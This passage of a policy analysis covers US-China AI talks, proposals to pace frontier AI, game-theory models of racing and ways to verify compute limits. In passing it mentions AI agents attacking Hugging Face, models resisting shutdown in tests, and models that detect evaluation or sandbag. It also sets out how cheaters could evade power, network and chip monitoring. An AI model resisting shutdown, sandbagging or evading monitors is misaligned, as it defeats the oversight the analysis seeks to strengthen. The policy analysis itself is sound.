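- about 17 February: overseas data centers above the limit need a license

There is perhaps a 75% chance that the governments extend or replace the truce before it expires. Both showed restraint in November, and Beijing wanted a longer extension than the two months agreed in September. But Bessent had hoped for "a bigger deal", according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026), and Trump has been less able to deliver one since the midterms. If the truce collapsed, the governments would more likely stop scheduling the AI Dialogue than announce its end. There is perhaps a 20% chance that one side publicly suspends the Dialogue over trade or technology by the end of 2027.

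### Ways to keep the disputes apart

McGuire recommends leaving chips off the agenda, and the negotiators have partly done so. Infostart's *Az AI-biztonságról is egyeztetett Kína és Amerika a csütörtöki Trump–Hszi csúcs előtt* (2026), a Hungarian account, cites a Reuters report that the negotiators did not discuss American controls on AI chips in New York in September. Chips also did not appear in China's summary of the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Keeping them off the agenda will be hard because they are China's biggest technological grievance. China's AI safety framework also lists export controls as a risk, so Chinese officials can claim that the controls belong in safety talks.

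The two governments could give the technical work to model testers and cyber emergency teams, who would meet on a fixed schedule whatever happened to tariffs. These groups would avoid some of the bad feeling between the trade teams but lose the quick access to the presidents that Bessent and He provide. American export rules could also hinder the meetings, since the blacklist includes at least one Chinese institute that works on AI safety.

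Both governments could easily sign a memorandum promising to keep the incident channel open during disputes. But the memorandum would not force either side to answer, and Beijing has refused calls in past crises to show its anger. The promise would be more believable if the two offices had already kept exchanging test messages throughout a tariff dispute.

To avoid surprises, each government could agree not to announce new technology restrictions in the two weeks before an AI meeting. Trump seems to see the value of this. On the day the data center rule came out, he told reporters that nobody would want to "insult China just before you get there", according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. His own administration published the rule anyway, which shows how hard such a promise would be to keep. Agencies in Washington disagree about China, Congress can act at any time, and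 prosecutors will not delay a smuggling case for diplomatic reasons.

To separate safety testing from copying, American companies could register Chinese safety researchers and give them limited access to a model with no secret alterations. The access would have to be enough for a proper test but too little to be useful for training. Few companies would volunteer, because Chinese laboratories that test models often train their own or work closely with developers. One proven case of copying by a registered tester would probably end the scheme.

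## Whether the two countries could agree to slow down

Sharing testing methods or warning each other about an escaped agent would not stop American and Chinese companies from building stronger models as fast as they can. Since September 2026, the heads of several American AI companies have called that speed dangerous. The United States could slow down alone for a while, but a lasting limit would need China's agreement.

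### Four proposals and what they would ask of China

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development (recursive self-improvement) and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He thought an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed placing outside evaluators in each company, then having companies in democracies agree on limits, and then coordinating with China and other authoritarian governments. He stressed that "pacing" would not halt training.

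Amodei's essay describes four levels of ambition for talks with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. The third level is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that Amodei compared this limit to the SALT agreements on nuclear missiles and thought it barely possible. He also asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026). Beijing would therefore have to slow down while accepting export controls meant to keep it behind.

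His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), is mainly about American law. It proposes a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor with no human involved. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before a new model could help build the next one, and Anthropic has started with a 14-day wait for its own models. A full pause is the most extreme option on Amodei's scale, but he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

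On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Laboratories would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman suggested basing the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, so lower scores are better. If the limits extended to China, its laboratories would have to report their scores and let somebody else judge their safeguards.

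Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Limiting perplexity would also push companies toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 suggests he is right, because its gains in hacking came from practical training that a limit on text prediction could easily have missed.

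*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, would have the United States and China lead a coalition that restricts large training runs and dangerous research until development could continue safely. The treaty would limit the computation used in training, measured in FLOP, and track AI chips to enforce the limits. People could keep using current AI, but Beijing would have to stop trying to catch up at the frontier and let others track its chips.

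In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described an arrangement that needs no formal agreement. If one country came close to dominating the world through AI, they argue, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and perhaps later by striking data centers. Fear of this should discourage every country from trying. China would have to accept that its data centers were vulnerable and believe that American ones were too. The weak point is that officials would have to guess when a rival's training run had become too dangerous to allow, which is harder than recognizing a missile launch, and a wrong guess could start a war between nuclear powers.

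### What Beijing has rejected

On 14 September, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded to Amodei's first essay by saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition will only disrupt the process of global AI governance", according to Business Standard's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). He also said all parties should work together on AI.

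Kendra Schaefer called this a rejection of a coordinated slowdown on the Trivium China Podcast, but Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that it answered the essay's framing and took no position on any particular way of pacing development. Zhao's reading fits Guo's words better, because Guo criticized how Americans talk about China and did not mention the speed of development.

State media were harsher. Global Times called the essay "packed with containment provisions targeting China" and a "Cold War playbook". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* attributes "Cold War playbook" to Xi, but the phrase comes from the newspaper's editorial. China Daily called the plan a "self-serving bid for profit". Such editorials show the official mood but don't commit the government to a policy.

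Chinese experts have questioned Anthropic's motives more than the idea of a limit. A research center at Fudan University noted that an earlier Anthropic proposal for a pause would require laboratories in several countries to stop together, with effective verification, so both the United States and China would need to take part. The center also saw the proposal as part of a company strategy that included defense work and lobbying. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua linked Amodei's position to competition from cheap Chinese models, according to CoinGape's *China Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Plan as "Cold War Playbook"*, a second-hand report on a cryptocurrency site.

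China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published the same day as Guo's remarks, also raises concern about the speed of AI development. Beijing has therefore rejected the claim that Chinese progress is the danger, and an American plan based on it. It has not publicly accepted or rejected an equal limit on both countries, and Washington has not offered one.

### Why each country would race

Suppose each government can either slow down or race. The payoffs below are invented, with the American result first and higher numbers better.

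| | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States slows** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **United States races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China slows, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing. Racing is better in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to China. So both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both slowed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

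An agreement can change the result if cheating is risky. Let p be the chance that the other country catches a cheater and responds by racing, which leaves both with 2. A cheater can then expect 4(1 − p) + 2p, or 4 − 2p. A country that keeps the agreement gets 3, so slowing is at least as good as cheating once p reaches one half.

That seems achievable, but it is enough only if the other country catches the cheater early. If the cheater has already gained a lead worth 3 by then, cheating brings 4 − p, which never falls below 3, so even certain detection would not deter it. False alarms also make an agreement harder to keep. If an honest country faces a 20% risk that its rival will wrongly accuse it and start racing, honesty brings only 2.8, and p has to reach 60% to deter cheating even when cheaters are caught early.

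Governments would also face this choice repeatedly. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race over many rounds, in which some players act safely at first and then copy the other side's last move. Copying can keep both sides acting safely if each expects many more rounds. It fails if a government believes the next AI model could decide the contest, because its rival would have no later round in which to retaliate.

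### How a shared catastrophe changes the choice

Those payoffs don't include the danger that worries Amodei and MIRI. Suppose that if either country races, there is a 15% chance of a disaster that lowers each country's payoff by 10. Each country then has an expected loss of 1.5, no matter who raced.

| | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States slows** | 3, 3 | −0.5, 2.5 |
| **United States races** | 2.5, −0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

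A country does better by slowing if it expects its rival to slow (a payoff of 3 instead of 2.5), but better by racing if it expects its rival to race (0.5 instead of −0.5). The result therefore depends on whether each country trusts the other to slow. If the danger added by a second racer carried an expected loss of more than 1, each country would do better to slow down whatever the other did.

Both governments have to believe in the danger. If only Washington did, Beijing would still race, and Washington's best response would be to race too. Even a milder fear can make an agreement easier to enforce. With an expected loss of 0.5 instead of 1.5, a 25% chance of catching a cheater would be enough.

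*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a fuller version of this game. It also assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, but it lets one country be ahead. The table applies the paper's formulas to a contest in which the winner takes everything and technological uncertainty is low. The last two columns show how bad a country must think a catastrophe would be, as a multiple of the value of winning safely, before it would pause.

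| Country's chance of winning if both act alike | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (leader) | 0.04 | 2.9 |
| 50% (equals) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 20% (follower) | 3.1 | 14.8 |

In the model, almost any fear of catastrophe is enough for the leader to join a mutual pause, but the follower joins only if its fear is strong. A country's recklessness causes a disaster only if that country wins. The follower probably won't win, so it adds little danger by racing, and if it does nothing it will probably lose anyway.

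This weakens the argument that a wider American lead would make Beijing readier to accept limits, because in the model a wider lead raises the follower's threshold for a mutual pause. But the model leaves out threats and side payments, which are central to that argument. The model also suggests that talk of total victory is harmful. If the winner's advantage over the loser were only 70% as large, that threshold would fall from 3.1 to 1.9. Trump's slogan, "whoever wins AI, wins", encourages Beijing to assume the worst case.

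Fear of catastrophe can encourage racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers a country that thinks its own AI would be safer than its rival's. Its extra incentive to race equals the harm from a disaster multiplied by the difference between the two projects' perceived chances of being safe. If the harm is 10 units, and officials think their own project is 90% likely to be safe and the rival's 80%, winning the race is worth an extra 1 unit. Officials in both countries could believe their own project is safer, and at least one side would be wrong.

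These models treat each country as a single person who makes one choice, but Trump faces elections, companies face investors, and Chinese agencies disagree with each other. Roussel and colleagues also leave out other countries, which they expect would make a pause harder, and uncertainty about who is ahead, which might make it easier. Above all, nobody knows the real payoffs, so an official who thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely can use the same formulas to justify racing.

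### The terms each side would want

Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. The terms of an agreement would determine how that gap changed. The table is based on the assumption that both countries would continue at their current pace without an agreement.

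| Terms | Effect on a seven-month gap | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze at today's levels | It lasts as long as the freeze | United States |
| Both countries develop at half speed | China needs 14 months to reach today's American level | Mostly the United States |
| Common ceiling, six months above today's best American models | American companies reach the ceiling in 6 months and Chinese ones in 13, so the gap closes | China |

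In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that Beijing will never accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. They would use the threat of "throttling" to push China toward a mutual agreement. Anthropic says that democracies "must lead in AI development and deployment". A ceiling that gives China equality would conflict with that aim, but if Goldstein and Salib are right, China would reject a freeze that preserves the American lead.

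*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) suggests that followers are also more tempted to take risks. In this laboratory experiment, pairs of players repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The player who got furthest won a prize, but a winner who had often chosen the unsafe option was more likely to lose everything. Falling behind made players more likely to choose the unsafe option. Governments have more time and advice than players in an experiment, but Chinese laboratories face a similar temptation to catch up by cutting corners on safety.

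The American lead in chips could make a common ceiling easier for Washington to accept. ChinaTalk reports that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. Even if both countries had equally capable models, American companies could run many more copies, so the United States would keep much of its economic and military advantage. Beijing would recognize this and might demand more chips in return for accepting the ceiling, which would bring export controls into the negotiation.

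### What if America slowed down alone?

If American companies halved their pace while Chinese companies kept theirs, China would close a seven-month gap in 14 months. ChinaTalk argues that this calculation is too pessimistic because Chinese companies learn so much from American ones. They train on American models' outputs (distillation), buy training materials more cheaply after American companies have paid for the first versions, and copy published ideas. It cites an Institute for Progress estimate that America's compute should put it about 13 months ahead, and that distillation cuts this lead roughly in half.

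On this view, an American slowdown would also slow Chinese companies by giving them less to copy. If their pace fell by a quarter, they would need 28 months to catch up instead of 14. The effect is plausible, but there is little evidence for its size. ChinaTalk also considers a rule that would make companies wait longer before releasing finished models. This would probably preserve the American lead but would not slow the development of dangerous abilities inside the companies.

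A slowdown without China is therefore more feasible than the simple payoffs suggest, but only for a limited time. According to Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, Amodei concedes that the size of democracies' lead limits how far they can slow down, and he thinks the lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Once Chinese companies came close to catching up, the pressure to speed up again would be intense. An agreement could remove that pressure by slowing both countries. It would also cover accidents in Chinese laboratories, which an American rule cannot prevent.

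American restraint might still help bring about an agreement. In the version of the game that depends on trust, each country needs a reason to think the other will slow down. An American slowdown could give China one, but only if Beijing could tell that the US had slowed development and not just paused public releases.

### Lessons and limits of nuclear arms control

The first important nuclear limits covered only what each side could check. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them from a distance, but allowed them underground.

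China's reaction to that treaty is more relevant to AI than the American-Soviet bargain, because when China has been behind, it has treated limits as a way for stronger powers to stay ahead. Beijing called the treaty "a big fraud" and tested its first bomb the next year. It signed a comprehensive test ban only in 1996, after completing its own series of tests. In 2020 a Chinese arms control official, Fu Cong, said that China would gladly join nuclear talks with the United States and Russia if Washington first reduced its arsenal to China's level.

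In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, the columnist Mark Beall recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing how long the US and the Soviet Union took to start coordinating on nuclear weapons after the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. The counterpart answered that things had turned out badly for the Soviets.

The first SALT agreement, in 1972, froze the number of missile launchers but not the warheads on each missile. The United States and the Soviet Union then put several warheads on many of their missiles, and their arsenals kept growing. A limit on perplexity or training compute could similarly push AI companies toward methods that the limit did not cover.

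AI differs from nuclear weapons in several ways that make an agreement harder to reach. AI training is much harder to observe than missile silos. Companies and governments also expect enormous profits from AI, which nuclear warheads never offered. The SALT negotiations took two and a half years, far longer than the current American lead in AI. However, an AI system, unlike a missile, could harm the country that built it before anyone decided to use it, which gives each government a selfish reason for restraint.

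### Whether an accident could make an agreement possible

An agreement is out of reach for now, mainly because neither president wants one. Trump rejects any slowdown, and Bessent has said that if China led in AI, "nothing else would matter". Xi is relying on AI for economic growth. American officials also lack the legal power to enforce a limit on US companies, and McGuire doubts that Beijing would keep a robust commitment.

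People who think this could change can point to how quickly the Trump administration became willing to discuss AI safety with China. American companies have changed their positions too. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's first essay within two days. The Center for American Progress urged the two governments to start discussing the pace of development in September, without expecting a treaty.

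Roussel and colleagues also argue that fear of losing control of AI is rising, which would make a mutual pause more likely. But most of their evidence comes from Western scientists, American polls and government actions such as Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump has since revoked. This is weak evidence of what Xi believes, and his view matters at least as much.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether slowing down is wise but want Washington to prepare for it. They recommend better ways to check that agreements are being kept, more diplomacy and a longer American lead. These aims could conflict. A longer lead would give Washington more time and bargaining power, but it could also make Beijing less willing to accept a limit.

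The effect of an AI accident on the chances of an agreement would depend on who suffered and who seemed responsible. The Cuban missile crisis frightened both leaders, and each knew that his own decisions had contributed to the danger. If an American AI agent shut down Chinese hospitals, Beijing might instead conclude that it needed stronger AI of its own. If China kept a failure secret, the Americans would learn nothing from it.

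Clear evidence from tests could be more persuasive than an accident. Suppose American testers found that models above a certain level of ability reliably resisted shutdown, and Chinese testers then saw the same behavior in Chinese models. Beijing would not have to trust Washington's account, and neither country could blame the other's engineers. The modest exchange of testing methods that Bessent has proposed could therefore help the two countries agree to slow down later.

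Without a major accident, the chance that the two governments agree on a binding limit on frontier AI development by the end of 2027 is perhaps 1%. If both were convinced that AI itself had caused a disaster, the chance of an agreement within the following year might rise to 15%. They would probably start with a brief, narrow measure, such as halting one kind of research for a few weeks during an investigation, because neither country would fall behind the other.

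## How limits on AI development could be verified

Neither the US nor China would slow its AI development on trust alone. In the simplest model of the race, a 50% chance of catching a cheater early was enough to sustain an agreement. To have that chance, each government would need to know how many AI chips the other country has, where they are, what they are computing, what the country's AI models can do, and whether anyone has released those models.

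Limits on releasing models are easiest to verify for open-weight models, because anyone can see when the weights are published. It is much harder to know whether a company is using an unreleased model internally. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) pointed out that a finished model's weights can also be copied unnoticed, and therefore proposed monitoring the chips that train large models. Most later work has followed this approach.

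### How large a training run could a country hide?

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second. In practice, a training run might achieve 40% of that. Over 180 days, or 15.6 million seconds, 10,000 such chips would perform:

10,000 × 0.4 × 10^15 × 15.6 million ≈ 6 × 10^25 operations

Each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, network and cooling, so the site would need 14 megawatts. Reaching 10^27 operations in the same time would take about 160,000 chips and 225 megawatts.

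The table compares runs of different sizes. Its treaty limits come from *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares eight proposals for international control.

| H100-class chips | Operations in 180 days | Power | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 10^24 | 0.2 MW | Level above which MIRI's draft treaty bans training |
| 10,000 | 6 × 10^25 | 14 MW | About three times the largest run behind any Chinese model released by October |
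| 16,000 | 10^26 | 22 MW | Threshold in China's draft export controls |
| 160,000 | 10^27 | 225 MW | Level above which two other proposals ban training |

American companies rarely publish how much computation their training runs use. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, and the largest runs of 2026 are probably bigger. A secret site with 10,000 H100s would therefore be large by Chinese standards but well short of what leading American companies use. It would be a small fraction of the size of the biggest AI data centers, which draw hundreds of megawatts. Newer chips do several times as much work as an H100, so a secret site would need fewer of them to do the same work.

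Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them and could probably trace many of the rest, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. If one country secretly had all of the unaccounted-for chips, and each was as fast as an H100, it could perform 10^27 operations in about a month. A secret stockpile that large is unlikely, but public records cannot rule it out.

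### Counting chips and checking where they are

Inspectors need a reliable list of chips before they can look for missing ones. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. ASML in the Netherlands makes all the extreme ultraviolet machines that print them, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and TSMC in Taiwan does most of the manufacturing and packaging. An agreement could require these companies to record every chip's serial number and owners to report every sale. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers, partly because several small sites can train one model together.

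With a good list of the chips registered at a site, inspectors could check a small random sample. If 5% of the chips were missing, checking 60 entries on the list would give inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip.

Fake equipment can defeat a careless inspection. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men connected to the server maker Super Micro over an alleged plot to smuggle chips to China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that the scheme used non-working copies of servers with the expected labels and serial numbers, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Inspectors should therefore check that machines work as well as reading their labels.

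Avellar and Grunewald also suggest asking owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. A chip smuggled to another country would probably arrive late or not at all. The method is cheap, since data centers already replace some faulty chips each year. A US-China agreement, however, would need a neutral place to send the chips.

Another method estimates a chip's location from how quickly it answers a message. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so if a chip answers a server within two milliseconds, round trip, it can be no more than 200 kilometers away. The chip signs its answer with a secret key so that another chip cannot answer for it. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. A cheater could steal the key, take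 over a server, or use an unusually fast private cable to make a distant chip seem closer. The method also cannot locate chips that are switched off, such as those stored in a warehouse.

### Looking for undeclared sites

Satellite images can show a data center's cooling equipment, though not what its computers are doing. A site with 10,000 H100 chips usually needs cooling towers or large water chillers, which look out of place next to a fairly small building. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 chips fits in a 12-meter shipping container.

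In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, software that looked for data centers in satellite images found all those above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed the smaller ones. Electricity records also have limits, because cryptocurrency mines and some factories use power steadily day and night, as data centers do. A foreign government would need the local utility's help to see the records.

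These results assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. A government could hide one by putting the chips in a factory that already uses a lot of power and cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders could not rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although one near the top of that range would be hard to hide. By the arithmetic above, 100,000 chips could perform 6 × 10^26 operations in six months, slightly more than the estimate for Grok 4.

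### Checking what declared chips compute

At a declared site, inspectors have to tell training apart from ordinary use, such as answering customers' questions. Shavit described a method in three steps:

1. Software in each chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory.
2. The developer keeps a record of the training run, including its data, settings and intermediate versions of the model.
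3. Inspectors choose chips at random and check, by repeating parts of the training, that the developer's record could have produced those fingerprints.

If a company declared a million chips and secretly used 160,000 of them for a banned run, a random sample of 20 would have a 97% chance of including at least one chip used in the run. If the run used only 10,000 chips, inspectors would need to sample about 300 for a 95% chance. The method works only if the company cannot falsify the fingerprints.

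**Sealed network monitors** avoid the need to trust the chips. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange data over cables. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya proposes splitting the light in the optical cables so that a monitor receives a copy of the data. The monitor turns the data into short codes called hashes and gives only those to the inspectors, while the company keeps the data. Inspectors can later ask the company to load the original data from a few randomly chosen moments into a sealed computer on site. If the company has changed any of it, the hashes will not match.

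The sealed computer then repeats the declared work to see whether it produces the same data. This catches a company that says it was answering customers when it was training. The main difficulty is that two runs of the same work can differ slightly because of rounding, so the check must allow small differences without letting a company use them to cheat. *OVIG* (2026), a method for checking training by sampling, sets that allowance from measurements of normal variation. Cryptographic proofs could avoid repeating the work but still require too much computation for routine training of large models.

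**Power meters** are simpler. In large training runs, chips alternate between calculating, which uses a lot of power, and exchanging results, which uses less. This cycle repeats about once a second, and a meter outside the building can detect it. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested this on simulated data. Its method detected at least 96% of runs when the operator did not try to hide them. The best disguise tested, varying the amount of work in each cycle, avoided detection in up to 73% of five-minute checks, but a full day of monitoring still detected at least 87% of disguised runs. The disguise also meant the operator needed 93% to 267% more compute to get the same result.

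These figures may be too optimistic, because nobody has yet tried the method at a real data center. The daily test also wrongly flags a compliant site 0.1% of the time, so two governments that monitored 100 sites would get about 37 false alarms a year. They would need an agreed way to investigate these alarms before anyone made an accusation.

Inspectors could also record the electrical pattern of each permitted task and flag anything that did not match it. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests this approach against operators who run training alongside the declared work. One weakness is that an operator could secretly run training while inspectors made the original recording.

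**Features built into chips** could provide the most detailed evidence, for example by proving which model and program a chip was running. But they require both governments to trust a processor that one country designed. A simpler measure would limit the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart describe a group of 128 chips with fast links to each other and very slow links to everything else. The group could still run a model that answers users' questions, but could not be used efficiently as part of a large training run.

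### Inspectors, interviews and whistleblowers

Inspectors could start work with existing technology if governments let them in. They could count machines, install cameras and stay at the most important sites. The United States has kept resident inspectors at its nuclear power plants since 1978. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country can demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member country, but none ever has. Countries have reason to be reluctant, because a failed search would embarrass the accuser.

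Inspectors who visit only declared sites can miss an entire secret program. In Iraq in the 1980s, the International Atomic Energy Agency checked declared nuclear facilities and did not detect the government's weapons project.

People who work on a secret project may reveal it. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) estimates that the researchers who matter most for frontier AI number in the thousands or tens of thousands, so an international body could interview many of them. It could also pay whistleblowers. An American program for reporting financial crime gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money that regulators collect, and has paid out more than $2 billion. Someone who exposed a state AI project would need protection more than money, and Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

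Whistleblowing would probably work better against the United States than against China. American companies employ many foreigners, staff change jobs often, and journalists can publish leaks. A Chinese engineer who revealed a state project could face a long prison sentence. American secrets might also stay hidden, since the US government has concealed large intelligence programs for years. Beijing might still expect a whistleblowing rule to expose mainly the United States, which would make the rule easier for China to accept and harder for Washington.

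### How ready the methods are

Most of the technical methods are not ready for a treaty. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes three technical layers of checks (features inside chips, network monitors, and physical sensors such as power meters) and three that depend on people (whistleblowers, interviews, and national intelligence). It finds that the layers that depend on people could start soonest, but that nobody knows how well they would work. A cheater could probably get around the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress.

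The value of using several layers of verification depends on whether they fail independently. If each of six independent layers had a 20% chance of catching a violation, together they would have a 74% chance. But a completely secret site would have no monitors, leaving only three layers with a combined chance of 49%.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) gives a more hopeful estimate, that countries cannot yet verify rules on what data centers compute but could after five years of serious effort. This is impressive because the estimate assumes that developers can spread training across many sites and that algorithms improve quickly, both of which make verification harder. But it also assumes steady political support, which research on US-China verification does not have.

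| Method | Readiness in December 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections and cameras | Ready if governments grant access | Hidden sites |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Ready, but of uncertain value | Fear of punishment |
| Satellite images | In use | Small or disguised sites |
| Chip registry | Possible within about a year for new exports | Existing and Chinese-made chips |
| Location checks by response time | Early versions exist | Chip security and trust |
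| Power meters | Tests on simulated data and single chips | Trials at real data centers |
| Sealed network monitors | Small pilots | Large networks and secure installation |
| Re-running declared work | Small pilots | A computer that both sides trust |
| Proof from features inside chips | Partly built | Protection against state hackers |

Very small trials have begun. Amodo, a hardware company, is building a pilot system with network monitors and repeated calculations on one rack of Nvidia H200s, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. Lucid Computing is fitting monitoring equipment to two servers with 16 H100s in total at a government-funded research institute. The institute's security testers will try to defeat the equipment without showing Lucid their plan in advance, and will publish the results even if the equipment fails.

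Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* calls the system "not a treaty-grade verification stack". Nobody knows how to expand it from two servers to 100,000 chips, and it cannot find undeclared chips. The project is still useful because few outsiders have seriously tried to break this kind of equipment, and governments should want to know about its weaknesses before they sign a treaty that depends on it.

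Verification may get more money and attention. In late July 2026, staff at the leading American AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing AI development. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace it deliberately (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

### What weakens a limit on compute

Even perfect monitoring of chips would not guarantee that AI stopped improving, because compute is only one ingredient.

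Better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language ability had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10^27 operations to train today would take about 1.3 × 10^26 in two years. A developer could then train it in 180 days with about 20,000 H100s and 28 megawatts, instead of 160,000 chips and 225 megawatts. The threshold would therefore have to keep falling, and inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller sites.

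Governments could restrict research on algorithms, but compliance would be even harder to check. Scher reports that about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, needed less computing capacity than eight H100 chips, which would fit in an office. Developers still need larger experiments to find out which ideas work in a frontier model, so a limit on large runs would slow them down.

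Reinforcement learning causes a different problem because most of its compute goes into the model's practice attempts at a task, which look a lot like answering customers. Bengio and colleagues found that improvements increasingly come from methods that developers apply after the initial training. GLM-5.3's gains in hacking are an example. A limit should therefore count all the compute that goes into a model, including reinforcement learning and work on earlier versions. MIRI's draft treaty sets a separate, lower limit of 10^23 operations for training after the initial stage.

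Developers can also spread training across many sites. The 160,000 chips needed for 10^27 operations could be split among 32 buildings, with 5,000 in each. Each building would draw about 7 megawatts, which is below the level at which satellites reliably find data centers. Training across long distances is less efficient, but a cheating government might accept the inefficiency. Tracking chips is the best defense, because 160,000 missing chips would leave a large gap in the registry wherever they were.

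Tests of finished models can catch some of what a compute limit misses. But models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, and a developer could train one to perform badly on purpose. Inspectors would also need to check that the company had given them its real model. They could compare a hash of the tested weights with a hash of the weights the company uses, but a match would show only that the two files are the same.

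These problems get worse as a pause goes on. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models an agreement under which countries stop improving their best AI systems but keep adding compute. A secret project can then match those systems sooner, which leaves the other country less time to respond. For instance, if a country doubled its stock of chips and diverted the same share to the secret project, the project would take half as long. A pause that lasted more than a year or two would therefore need increasingly tight monitoring or a limit on new chips.

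### Obstacles between Washington and Beijing

**Chinese officials distrust American chips.** On 31 July 2025 the CAC summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a less powerful chip that the company had designed for China. The CAC cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips, and experts' claims that Nvidia could locate its chips and shut them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches, and the CAC published no technical evidence.

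The accusation suited China's campaign to replace American chips, but the worry has some basis. In March 2026, a US House committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. If an American proposed the same feature as part of an AI agreement, the proposal would confirm Beijing's suspicion.

Monitors outside the chip are the best way to verify limits on AI development. Under Cankaya's design, each country can build its own monitor, both monitors receive the same light from the cable, and engineers compare the results, so neither side has to trust a processor the other has made. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a similar system. A university could afford to build a demonstration device, which by the paper's estimate would cost about as much as a small team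 of engineers for a few months.

Huawei designs AI chips that SMIC makes in China, so TSMC's records would not show how many exist. Inspectors would have to count chips at SMIC's factories, which Beijing would resist because the number would show how well American export controls are working. China could instead give the figures to a small international team that would report only whether they matched the declared total. Network monitors and power meters should work with Chinese chips too, though engineers would have to test them on each design.

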